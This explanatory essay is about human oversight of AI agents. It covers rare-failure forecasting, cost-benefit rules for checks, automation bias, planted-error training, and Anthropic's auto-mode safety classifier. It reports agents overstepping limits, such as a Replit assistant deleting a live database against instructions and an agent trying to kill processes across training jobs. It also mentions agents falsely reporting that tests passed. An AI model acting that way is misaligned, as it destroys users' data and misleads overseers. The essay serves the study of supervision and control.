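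A second approach is to look for near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, since the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one occasion and a harmful one on another. A prompt with a probability of 1 per cent can therefore serve as a warning even if every answer so far has been safe.

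The forecast uses the ten highest probabilities in the test. The researchers convert each probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q). Among the most dangerous prompts, the score tends to rise by the same amount each time the prompts become ten times rarer, so the researchers can fit a straight line and extend it. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, a rise of 0.29. Two more rises of that size give a score of −1.36, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should have about a 2 per cent chance.

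Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on average behaviour. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

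A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast with that margin is much better than a clean record, which gives no forecast. The forecasts can change noticeably with the choice of test prompts, because they depend on only ten values. They also assume that future prompts will be of the same kind as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users or attackers change their approach.

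The method might work poorly for a very consistent agent. If an agent either always or never fails on a given task, every failure probability is 0 or 1. A test without failures would then contain only zeros, with no near misses to fit a line to.

More recent methods try to measure very small probabilities directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. Researchers draw answers from a source that produces harmful ones more often, then give each answer less weight to correct for this. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the estimates mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

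*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It divides the path to a rare output into stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if each of three stages has a 1 in 100 chance, the rare output has a 1 in a million chance, and researchers can measure each stage with a few thousand samples.

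*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals inside the model to spot unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a harmful result, and devotes more of its samples to them. This needs no additional training, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial agent rarely have.

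These methods estimate the chance that a model writes a particular kind of text, but an agent's failure may develop over dozens of steps. They also need a rule for identifying the failure in every sample. In some tests, Jones and colleagues could search for a word, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. If an agent misreads a bug report, its patch contains no such word.

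## How should trust allow for rare but severe errors?

A supervisor should decide how much to trust an agent separately for each kind of action, taking into account how much harm a failure would do. The actions that fail least often sometimes need the most checking, because their failures can do the most harm. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as a case of an agent that seemed capable in its developer's tests but failed in use.

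### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can match a system's capabilities. One is calibration, which concerns the level of trust. Another is *resolution*, which is how far trust changes when capability changes. Suppose an update cuts an agent's success rate from 99 to 80 per cent, but its supervisor's trust falls only from 9 out of 10 to 8.5. The supervisor's trust has poor resolution because it changed little after a large drop in capability.

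Trust has *functional specificity* if it differs between the system's functions, and *temporal specificity* if it follows changes over time or between situations. A supervisor whose trust has temporal specificity might watch an agent more closely in the week after the company moves to a new database.

Lee and See report that some people's trust changes substantially with a machine's capability, while other people's trust changes relatively little. They cite a 1993 experiment that compared people with a higher and lower general tendency to trust automation. When the success rate was constant, the more trusting group caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures and the less trusting group caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting to the particular system they use, though they say this needs more research. Choosing supervisors for their general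 suspicion of machines might therefore be a mistake.

All three properties concern what a system can do, not what its failures cost. Suppose an agent gets 99 per cent of routine code edits and 99.9 per cent of database commands right. A supervisor whose trust was perfectly calibrated and specific would trust it more with database commands. But if a bad edit costs $50 to repair and a bad database command costs $100,000, that trust is a poor guide to what to check, even though it is accurate. The cost of a failure should affect how much the supervisor relies on the agent, even if it does not change their trust.

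### When is a check worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that an action fails, L the loss if it does, d the chance that a check catches the failure in time, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, the expected total is c + p(1 − d)L. The check therefore pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

In the following table, a check costs $1, or about a minute of someone's time, and catches half of all failures.

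| | Chance of failure | Loss from a failure | Expected saving from a check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine edit** | 1% | $50 | $0.25 | Skip |
| **Database command** | 0.1% | $100,000 | $50 | Check |

The database command fails a tenth as often as the edit, yet checking it is worth 200 times as much.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions, of which 990 are routine edits and ten are database commands. A single level of trust for the whole agent would hide rare but severe errors.

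| What the supervisor checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | $0 | $1,495 | $1,495 |
| **Everything** | $1,000 | $748 | $1,748 |
| **Only database commands** | $10 | $995 | $1,005 |

A supervisor who trusts the agent either completely or not at all can choose only between the first two rows, and checking nothing is the better of the two. Checking only the database commands, as in the third row, costs much less than either, because those commands make up 1 per cent of the actions but two-thirds of the expected loss.

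The supervisor is unlikely to learn this from experience. The 1,000 actions should include about ten failed edits, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that they include a failed database command. Most supervisors would conclude that the agent is right 99 per cent of the time and that its mistakes cost $50 each, which is true for nearly all of its actions.

### Optimal sampling

The rule also makes Moray and Inagaki's argument that checking less can be the best policy more precise. That argument is part of why they object to the word "complacency". A supervisor who skips the 990 edits will miss about ten failures but will still have made the right decision.

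The same reasoning applies to someone who monitors a machine continuously, where each glance is a small check. In the 1993 flight simulation, a fault stayed visible for ten seconds. If the computer misses m faults an hour, a glance has an m/360 chance of finding one, provided that glances are at least ten seconds apart and the person recognises every fault they see. A glance is then worthwhile when

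m × L / 360 > c

where c is now the cost of a glance, including whatever the person neglects in order to look. The computer missed 12 faults an hour in its more successful version and 42 in the less successful one. Glancing therefore pays if missing a fault is as bad as the cost of 30 glances in the first case, or about nine in the second.

If missing a fault is worse than having to look 30 times, the best schedule for both versions is to look every ten seconds. This may explain the odd result in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, where the ideal schedule did not depend on how often the automation failed. The ideal schedule would change if the automation were much better. If the computer missed one fault in 1,000 hours, missing a fault would have to be as bad as having to look 360,000 times before looking every ten seconds was worthwhile.

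### When nobody knows the failure rate

The rule depends on p, which supervisors seldom know. A cautious supervisor can instead use the upper bound that a clean record puts on the failure rate. With the figures above, skipping the check on a routine edit is right if p is below 4 per cent, and 75 edits without a failure are enough to show this. Skipping the check on a database command is right only if p is below 0.002 per cent, which would take 150,000 commands without a failure to show. The required numbers of edits and commands double if the checks catch only half the failures. A supervisor could reasonably stop checking edits within weeks, but might never have enough evidence to stop checking database commands.

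The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, so using the bound leads to some unnecessary checks. This matters little when the checks are easy and a mistake could do serious harm, but a company that applied the bound to every minor action would do a lot of checking for little benefit.

When errors are rare but severe, supervisors have to rely heavily on evidence other than an agent's track record. Lee and See list three kinds of information that support trust: *performance* (the system's past and present results), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (what its designers built it to do). A clean record is evidence about performance only. A supervisor can learn about process by checking whether the agent can reach the live database or only a copy of it, without waiting for the agent to run 150,000 commands.

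A supervisor who follows the rule strictly and never checks routine edits will also fail to notice if an update raises the edits' failure rate from 1 to 10 per cent, at which point each check would save $2.50. An occasional check can therefore be worth making for the information, even if the errors it catches do not cover its cost.

Irreversible losses are harder to handle. The rule treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $100. This is reasonable for a large company that runs thousands of such commands and can absorb a few failures, but not for a small company that one failure would bankrupt. Other harms, such as publishing someone's medical records, have no agreed price. In these cases, setting a maximum probability for each level of harm may make more sense. Aviation certification does this, as Rabanser and colleagues describe, by classing hazards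 as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and requiring more severe hazards to be less likely.

### Poor checks and too many checks

The example assumed that a check catches half of all failures for both kinds of action. The real rate is probably lower for database commands, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In Anthropic's experiment, only about 5 per cent of testers refused a dangerous command after 50 or more requests. At that rate, a $1 check of a database command would still save $5 on average, and checking would remain worthwhile until the rate fell to 1 per cent.

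But that check would leave $95 of the $100 expected loss. A check can be worth its price under this rule and still leave far too much risk, so a supervisor should also compare different checks. If a half-hour review of the command cost $30 and caught 80 per cent of failures, it would save $80, for a net gain of $50, compared with $4 for the one-minute check. For the routine edit, even a perfect check would save only 50 cents.

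Excessive checking also has drawbacks. Lee and See call it *disuse* when people reject automation that would have helped. Their example is paper mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost some of the benefits. A company that requires a person to approve every action may similarly lose most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Checking minor actions could also make important checks worse. Suppose approving 990 edits tires a supervisor so much that their detection rate for database commands falls from 50 to 5 per cent. The ten database checks would then prevent an expected loss of $50 instead of $500. The $450 difference is a cost of checking the edits, although the price of each check doesn't include it. The size of this effect in real workplaces is uncertain.

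### Scoring failures by severity

Benchmarks have a similar problem to supervisors, since an average success rate treats all failures alike. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each get 80 per cent of tasks right, but that nobody would consider interchangeable. One occasionally misnames a folder or misplaces a file. The other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct.

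To measure this difference on τ-bench's airline tasks, the team had GPT-4o read the full record of each run and look for broken rules. Examples include refunding the wrong amount, cancelling a booking without the customer's consent and failing to verify a customer's identity. The scores are

compliance = share of tasks with no violation

harm score = 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation

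safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

A task is as severe as its worst violation, which counts as 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in ten tasks out of 100, and the worst violation is low in eight of them, medium in one and high in one. Its compliance is 0.9, the average severity across those ten tasks is 0.35, and its safety score is 0.965.

Measuring compliance means counting violations even when they do no harm. An agent that skips the identity check has broken a rule even if the caller is the account holder, and an impostor could exploit the same shortcut.

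The safety formula multiplies the probability of a violation by its severity, much as p × L does, but its severity scale is very compressed. A high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, while the database failure above cost 2,000 times as much as the bad edit. An agent with low-severity violations in 4 per cent of tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one with high-severity violations in 1 per cent.

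The team compressed the scale further when it converted GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10, and the team counted ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 as low, up to 8 as medium and above 8 as high. The instructions to GPT-4o listed exposure of personal data as an example of an error rated between 6 and 8, so a leak of customers' details would typically count half as much as the destruction of data.

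Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. An agent might behave safely in 99 per cent of tasks and cause catastrophic harm in the rest. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, this agent would score only 0.0025 less than an otherwise identical agent that never caused harm. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a problem, whatever the other scores. This is sensible, but the safety score is also an average over tasks, so a company should also look at the number of severe violations.

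The newest models in the study broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most of the violations were of low or medium severity. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind. But the study can't rule out rare but severe errors. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and a violation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run has an 88 per cent chance of never appearing. GPT-4o may also have missed some violations, and the team lists its reliance on a language model as a limitation.

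### How accurate is accurate enough?

If an agent almost never failed, it might hardly matter whether its few failures were consistent or predictable. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent working on its own in a high-stakes setting would need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accurate before its other properties stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

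The post does not derive this range, but the rule for checking gives similar figures. If a check costs $1 and catches half of all failures, checking stops being worthwhile at 99.9 per cent accuracy when a failure costs $2,000, and at 99.999 per cent when it costs $200,000. For the $50 edit, it stops being worthwhile at 96 per cent. The right threshold therefore varies between agents, and between actions by the same agent.

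Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. They compare this to fairness, since a classifier that never makes mistakes cannot make more of them about one group of people than another. But they argue that current agents are too far from perfection for this to matter in practice. GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 79.5 per cent of the airline tasks, would have to cut its failures about 200-fold to reach 99.9 per cent. Newer models have appeared since, so the gap may already be smaller.

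How quickly agents could close the gap is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues note that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100 per cent in three years. They find this implausible because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. If going from 90 to 99 per cent took two years, for example, reaching 99.999 per cent would take another six. They do not test this expectation, but it is plausible given the diminishing returns that Littlewood and Strigini found when engineers repaired software faults.

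The objection is stronger for consistency than for severity. An agent that is right in 99 per cent of its runs cannot score below 0.96 for outcome consistency, so the score adds little to what the success rate already shows. But the errors in the remaining 1 per cent could be anything from misnamed folders to deleted documents. It also matters whether a supervisor can tell in advance which tasks the agent is likely to get wrong.

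Suppose an agent fails on 100 of 10,000 tasks, each failure costs $100, and a check costs $1 and catches half of all failures. If the failures are scattered at random, a check saves an average of 50 cents, which is less than it costs, so the best policy is to check nothing and lose $10,000. If all the failures fall within a recognisable group of 200 tasks, checking that group costs $200 and saves $5,000. The agent's accuracy is the same in both cases, but the total cost is $5,200 in the second, about half as much.

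### Errors that people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can learn where a system fails. They hired workers online to play a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. A worker could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that found the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore makes money on average only when Marvin's chance of being wrong is below 20 per cent.

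The researchers decided at random which kinds of object were defective, so workers could not use their own knowledge to judge the objects. To earn a high score, they had to learn when Marvin made mistakes. In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object of one kind, such as small circles, and right about everything else. Workers gradually learned the pattern. One worker began by rejecting Marvin's judgements of small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. This worker made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before realising that colour was irrelevant.

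Workers earned less when Marvin was wrong about two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it was wrong about one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more features to consider.

Randomness also made learning harder. Workers still improved when Marvin was wrong about 70 or 85 per cent of the objects in the problem group and never wrong about the others. But when it was wrong about 85 per cent of the problem group and 15 per cent of everything else, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half. This may be partly because they had less to gain. Accepting Marvin's judgement outside the problem group was still the best choice, but it earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4.

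Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can lead to different results when people work with them, and that a slightly less accurate system may be the better choice if its errors are easier to learn. Each version of the game had only 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, so the results describe people who were doing fairly well. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors, so there is little other evidence to compare these results with.

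An update can make people's knowledge of a system's errors out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which replacing a system with a more accurate one could worsen the combined results of people and system, because the new system made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one. Suppose an agent always fails on refunds, which are 10 per cent of its work, and its supervisor handles every refund personally, so no errors get through. A new version handles refunds perfectly but fails on a different 5 per cent of tasks. The agent's accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, but until the supervisor discovers the new pattern, 5 per cent of tasks will have an uncaught error, up from zero.

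### Predictable failures and predictable appearance

Consistency can help a supervisor if it makes failures easy to anticipate. An agent whose reports always look tidy is predictable, but their tidiness doesn't help the supervisor predict whether the next report will be right.

A supervisor needs some visible feature that separates likely failures from likely successes, as size and shape did in Bansal's game. The supervisor can then use a higher p in the checking rule for some actions and a lower p for others. If good and bad reports look equally polished, a polished appearance is no reason to change p.

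A repeated failure also becomes predictable only after someone has found it. A supervisor without the project's tests would have learned nothing from the repeated Astropy failures. Marvin's errors were easy to learn partly because workers found out after every choice whether it was right.

Rare, severe failures are the hardest to learn about from experience. By the time the worker understood the small circles, they had wrongly accepted at least five of Marvin's judgements, at a cost of 80 cents. If database commands fail once in 1,000 times and each failure costs $100,000, seeing five failures would take about 5,000 commands and cost $500,000. For errors like these, someone has to find the pattern by testing the agent on a copy of the database, where a failure does no harm, and tell the supervisor before the agent starts work.

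## What helps supervisors catch the failures that remain?

Supervisors catch more failures if they have recently had to deal with some, and several remedies work by giving them that experience. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and search tasks that lasted an hour or two, and very little of it involves AI agents. One company's automated reviewer has done far better than people at catching dangerous commands.

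### Training with real failures

Seeing a machine fail helps people more than hearing that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) studied 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during an hour of practice.

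In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. About eight of the ten students who had received only the warning (80 per cent) also missed this fault, compared with about two of the 11 who had seen the aid fail (18 per cent). The groups were small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The students who had seen the aid fail also looked up information more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

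The advantage had almost disappeared by the aid's second miss, three faults later, which 18 per cent of the trained group and 22 per cent of the other group overlooked. The gap narrowed because the other students improved, not because the training wore off. They had probably learned the same lesson from the first miss. This kind of training is therefore most valuable when the first real failure could be a disaster. The students were tested straight after the practice, so the results don't show whether the training would still help after months of correct operation.

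The lesson also did not carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the two groups did about equally badly. A fifth of those who made this mistake had looked at all the information that contradicted the aid. An earlier experiment by the same researchers gave trainees false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look harder for faults when the aid raised no alarm.

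Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiments are more encouraging, and suggest that exposure to failures helps people with the kind of failure they have met. A supervisor who had practised on an agent's faulty patches might still believe its false report that all the tests had passed. A good course would need examples of both, which someone would first have to collect.

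### Taking the job back

Another remedy is to make people occasionally do the automated part of the job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions (*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, 1996). Participants steered and managed fuel while the automation monitored the engine. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes.

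All groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. In the 40 minutes after the ten minutes of manual work, the group that had taken over caught significantly more than people whose automation had run throughout, so the benefit outlasted the manual work, at least for a while. The manual work took up ten of the 90 minutes, or 11 per cent of the time that automation would otherwise have saved.

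A less demanding version, in which only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard had to take over, also worked. But the researchers could apply this standard because they had created every failure and knew who had missed it, whereas an employer usually doesn't know who has missed a failure.

Someone who monitors an engine by hand has to find every fault, including the ones the automation would have caught. At the fault rate of the 1993 experiment, they would have to find 16 faults in ten minutes instead of two. If the method works because it gives people more faults to find, writing code by hand may not be the best equivalent for an agent's supervisor. It might be better to review the agent's work before the automatic tests run, when it still contains the errors those tests would catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, but mainly to preserve the skills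 supervisors need to judge an agent's output.

Sharpe and Tyndall recommend a simpler option in *Designing for human attention*: breaks and rotation. They report that attention recovers quickly after a short break, and that some hospitals arrange a second review of cases that a clinician completed when lapses were likely. They also describe an experiment in which people's accuracy returned to its initial level once they learned that their performance would affect how much longer they had to work. Part of the decline in accuracy is therefore a loss of motivation, which doesn't fit easily with their view that lapses are biologically inevitable.

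Breaks can at best return supervisors' attention to its level at the start of a session. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so breaks that fully restored their attention would not have prevented most of the misses.

### Planting errors

Airports in many countries use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take further training.

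Planted targets may also make people better at finding real ones. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for guns and knives, which were rare. They interrupted the search with a short burst of images, half of which contained a weapon, and told people after each image in the burst whether they had been right. People then missed fewer weapons in the ordinary images. According to Caruso and colleagues, the burst made people more willing to report a target, and this lasted into later blocks where targets were rare again.

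*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Scattering the planted items through the task worked about as well as presenting them in a single burst. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, 81 people found 68.7 per cent of the real targets without planted items and 74.4 per cent with them, so the planted items prevented just under a fifth of the misses.

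That experiment added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary searches, which contained only 30 real targets. An employer would have to plant errors on a similar scale to be confident of a similar benefit. Suppose one agent report in 100 contains a serious error. Planting ten faulty reports for every 100 real reports would raise the share of faulty reports to 10 per cent, the same as the share of targets in Becker's first experiment before the team added any. Raising it to 25 per cent, the share after the team added them, would take 32 planted reports for every 100 real ones, and the supervisor would have to read them all.

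The benefit was also limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. When every planted item was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and the reverse was true when every planted item was an O. Eye tracking showed that people looked at about as many items as before but looked first at those resembling the more frequently planted target, which may explain this. A supervisor who kept finding planted false citations might similarly become very good at checking citations but no better at noticing that an agent had misread its instructions. Becker and colleagues think that planting varied items might help people find a whole category, such as weapons, but they have not tested this.

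False alarms stayed below about 2 per cent in these experiments, but a T, once found, is easier to recognise than an error in an agent's work. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening task in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. Suppose planted errors raise a supervisor's detection rate by 6 percentage points and their false-alarm rate by 2. In 1,000 reports with ten serious errors, the supervisor would catch 0.6 more errors on average and raise about 20 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 33 times as bad as investigating a false alarm, which may be true of database commands but not of routine edits.

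Evidence from real workplaces is thin. Becker and colleagues report that detection was better at airports that had adopted the projection system, and that screeners found their work more engaging with it. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are secret. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. A single reader might still do better with test cases than without them.

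Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving a break, a different task or more training to supervisors who miss them. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a score can stop measuring good supervision once people work to improve the score. The planted errors must also be harmless. In Anthropic's experiment this was easy, because the dangerous command existed only as text on the screen. A defect planted in code is riskier, since someone has to remove it if the supervisor approves it.

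Planted errors may be more useful for measuring supervision than for improving it. If a supervisor catches 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 90 per cent. A company needs this rate to interpret a record without failures, and has few other ways to get it. The rate applies only to errors like the planted ones, which are probably easier to invent, and perhaps to spot, than an agent's own subtle misreadings.

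### Asking a different question

Changing how people search has mostly had disappointing results. Becker and colleagues list several methods that failed to stop people missing rare targets, including showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at and dividing the image into two halves. Making people wait before they answer has had mixed results, so a countdown before the "approve" button becomes active is not an obvious solution for people supervising agents.

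Researchers completely removed the tendency to miss rare targets by asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether one was present. But this method flags an item in every image, even when there is no target. When other researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item really was a target, people went back to missing rare ones. A supervisor might likewise benefit from having to name the step most likely to be wrong in an agent's plan, but would still have to decide whether it was wrong.

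Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's, so that its answer does not influence theirs. For the Astropy bug, a supervisor might have written that the array should keep its type. A patch that left the conversion in place and added a warning would then have clearly failed that requirement. Writing this down first takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. The paper did not test the idea with agents. Such tests matter because at least one new display for agents has increased supervisors' confidence without making them meaningfully more accurate.

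Supervisors could also make fewer but larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together. With an hour a day for approvals, a supervisor could spend 12 seconds on each of 300 commands, or three minutes on each of 15 batches of 20 commands and have 15 minutes left. A larger share of reviews would also contain a fault. If one command in 200 is faulty and the faults are independent, about one batch in ten contains a fault. But the supervisor then has to find the fault among many lines, and a review at the end comes too late to stop a command that has already deleted something.

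Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single permission requests, which may mean they pay closer attention to larger decisions, although many of those rejections are unrelated to errors. It is probably safest to let supervisors review reversible work in batches and to require separate approval for the few irreversible actions.

### Checking where runs disagree

A company can also run the agent several times on each task and have a person review only the tasks where its answers differ. Mehta's HotpotQA results allow a rough estimate of how well this would work with three runs.

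| | Questions a person would review | Share of wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 46% | 74% |
| **GPT-5** | 45% | 68% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 38% | 59% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 35% | 38% |

For the first three models, the reviewer would see about one and a half times as many errors as in a random selection of the same size. With Claude, about 29 per cent of the selected answers would be wrong, compared with 18.5 per cent overall. Seeing errors more often should also help the reviewer stay alert. For Gemini, the selection would be hardly better than random.

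A reviewer would have a chance to catch these errors but might still miss some. The method triples the cost of running the agent, and it could be dangerous for tasks that change a live system, unless each run works on its own copy. Errors that the agent repeats every time would never reach the reviewer, so a company should also send the reviewer a random sample of the tasks on which the runs agreed. Agents with much lower error rates may behave differently from these four.

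### An automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. Anthropic describes an internal case in which the classifier stopped an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

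Anthropic tested the classifier on the same dangerous commands it had shown to 1,053 paid testers. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent, and did equally well early and late in a session. The company's figures can be used to calculate how often the tester and the classifier both caught a command.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
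| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human check to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943. People did worse on the commands that the classifier allowed, refusing 5 per cent of them compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Some commands may have looked less dangerous to both people and the classifier.

A classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent on this test, so the rate of false alarms matters too. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, it blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down, but the figure includes both justified blocks and any false alarms.

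Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

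This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 24 sessions with serious harm, but the system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions. The rates would then be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published percentages cannot rule it out. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes.

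Anthropic sells the agent, and auto mode lets customers run it for longer without interruption, so the company benefits from favourable results. An independent test that included harmless commands would be more convincing. Still, the gap between 89 and 13.6 per cent is so wide that the classifier would probably keep a large lead even if Anthropic's choice of commands favoured it.

### Watching the reviewer

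People tend to stop watching an automated reviewer that has a high and steady success rate. Suppose two commands in 1,000 are dangerous and the classifier blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous ones. About one command in 4,500 would then be a dangerous one that gets through, so a person monitoring the classifier's decisions would have even less reason to expect a failure than a person monitoring the agent.

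The same problem does arise with the classifier, but for dangerous commands it matters less than it might seem. If people stopped looking altogether, the classifier would let through 11 per cent of the commands in Anthropic's test, while the testers let through 86 per cent.

The loss could be greater for errors that the classifier is not designed to catch. A patch based on a misreading of a bug report is neither destructive nor irreversible, so it falls outside what the classifier is meant to block. If supervisors took a session without blocks as a sign that the work was sound, they might check the code less carefully than before. Nobody appears to have tested whether they do.

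A classifier is much easier to test than a person. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous commands of a certain kind, a company would need to see it block about 3,000 independent examples without a miss. That is too many for a supervisor to sit through, but the company can run the test on a classifier and repeat it after every update. Someone still has to think of the dangerous commands, so the test would provide little evidence about kinds that nobody had imagined.

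In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This directs users' attention to the sessions where something is most likely to be wrong, although they may know little about what the agent has been doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' results suggest that human review will help only if approval requests are few and the reviewer has the time and knowledge to judge them.

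### A legal duty to stay aware

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns human oversight. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override or disregard that output. They must also stay alert to automation bias and overreliance.

Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to help much on its own. The students who overlooked the spacecraft aid's first miss had been explicitly warned that it could fail, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that rules of this kind give little guidance on whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. Someone with 12 seconds for each approval may know about automation bias and still not have time to read the command.

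The other abilities on the list may matter more. A supervisor who notices a failure can prevent harm only if they have the means and the authority to stop the agent, and a legal requirement can help them get both. The duty to stay vigilant could also have more effect if employers had supervisors practise on real failures and regularly measured how often they caught them. Supervisors who were only told about automation bias would be in much the same position as the students who had received only a warning.
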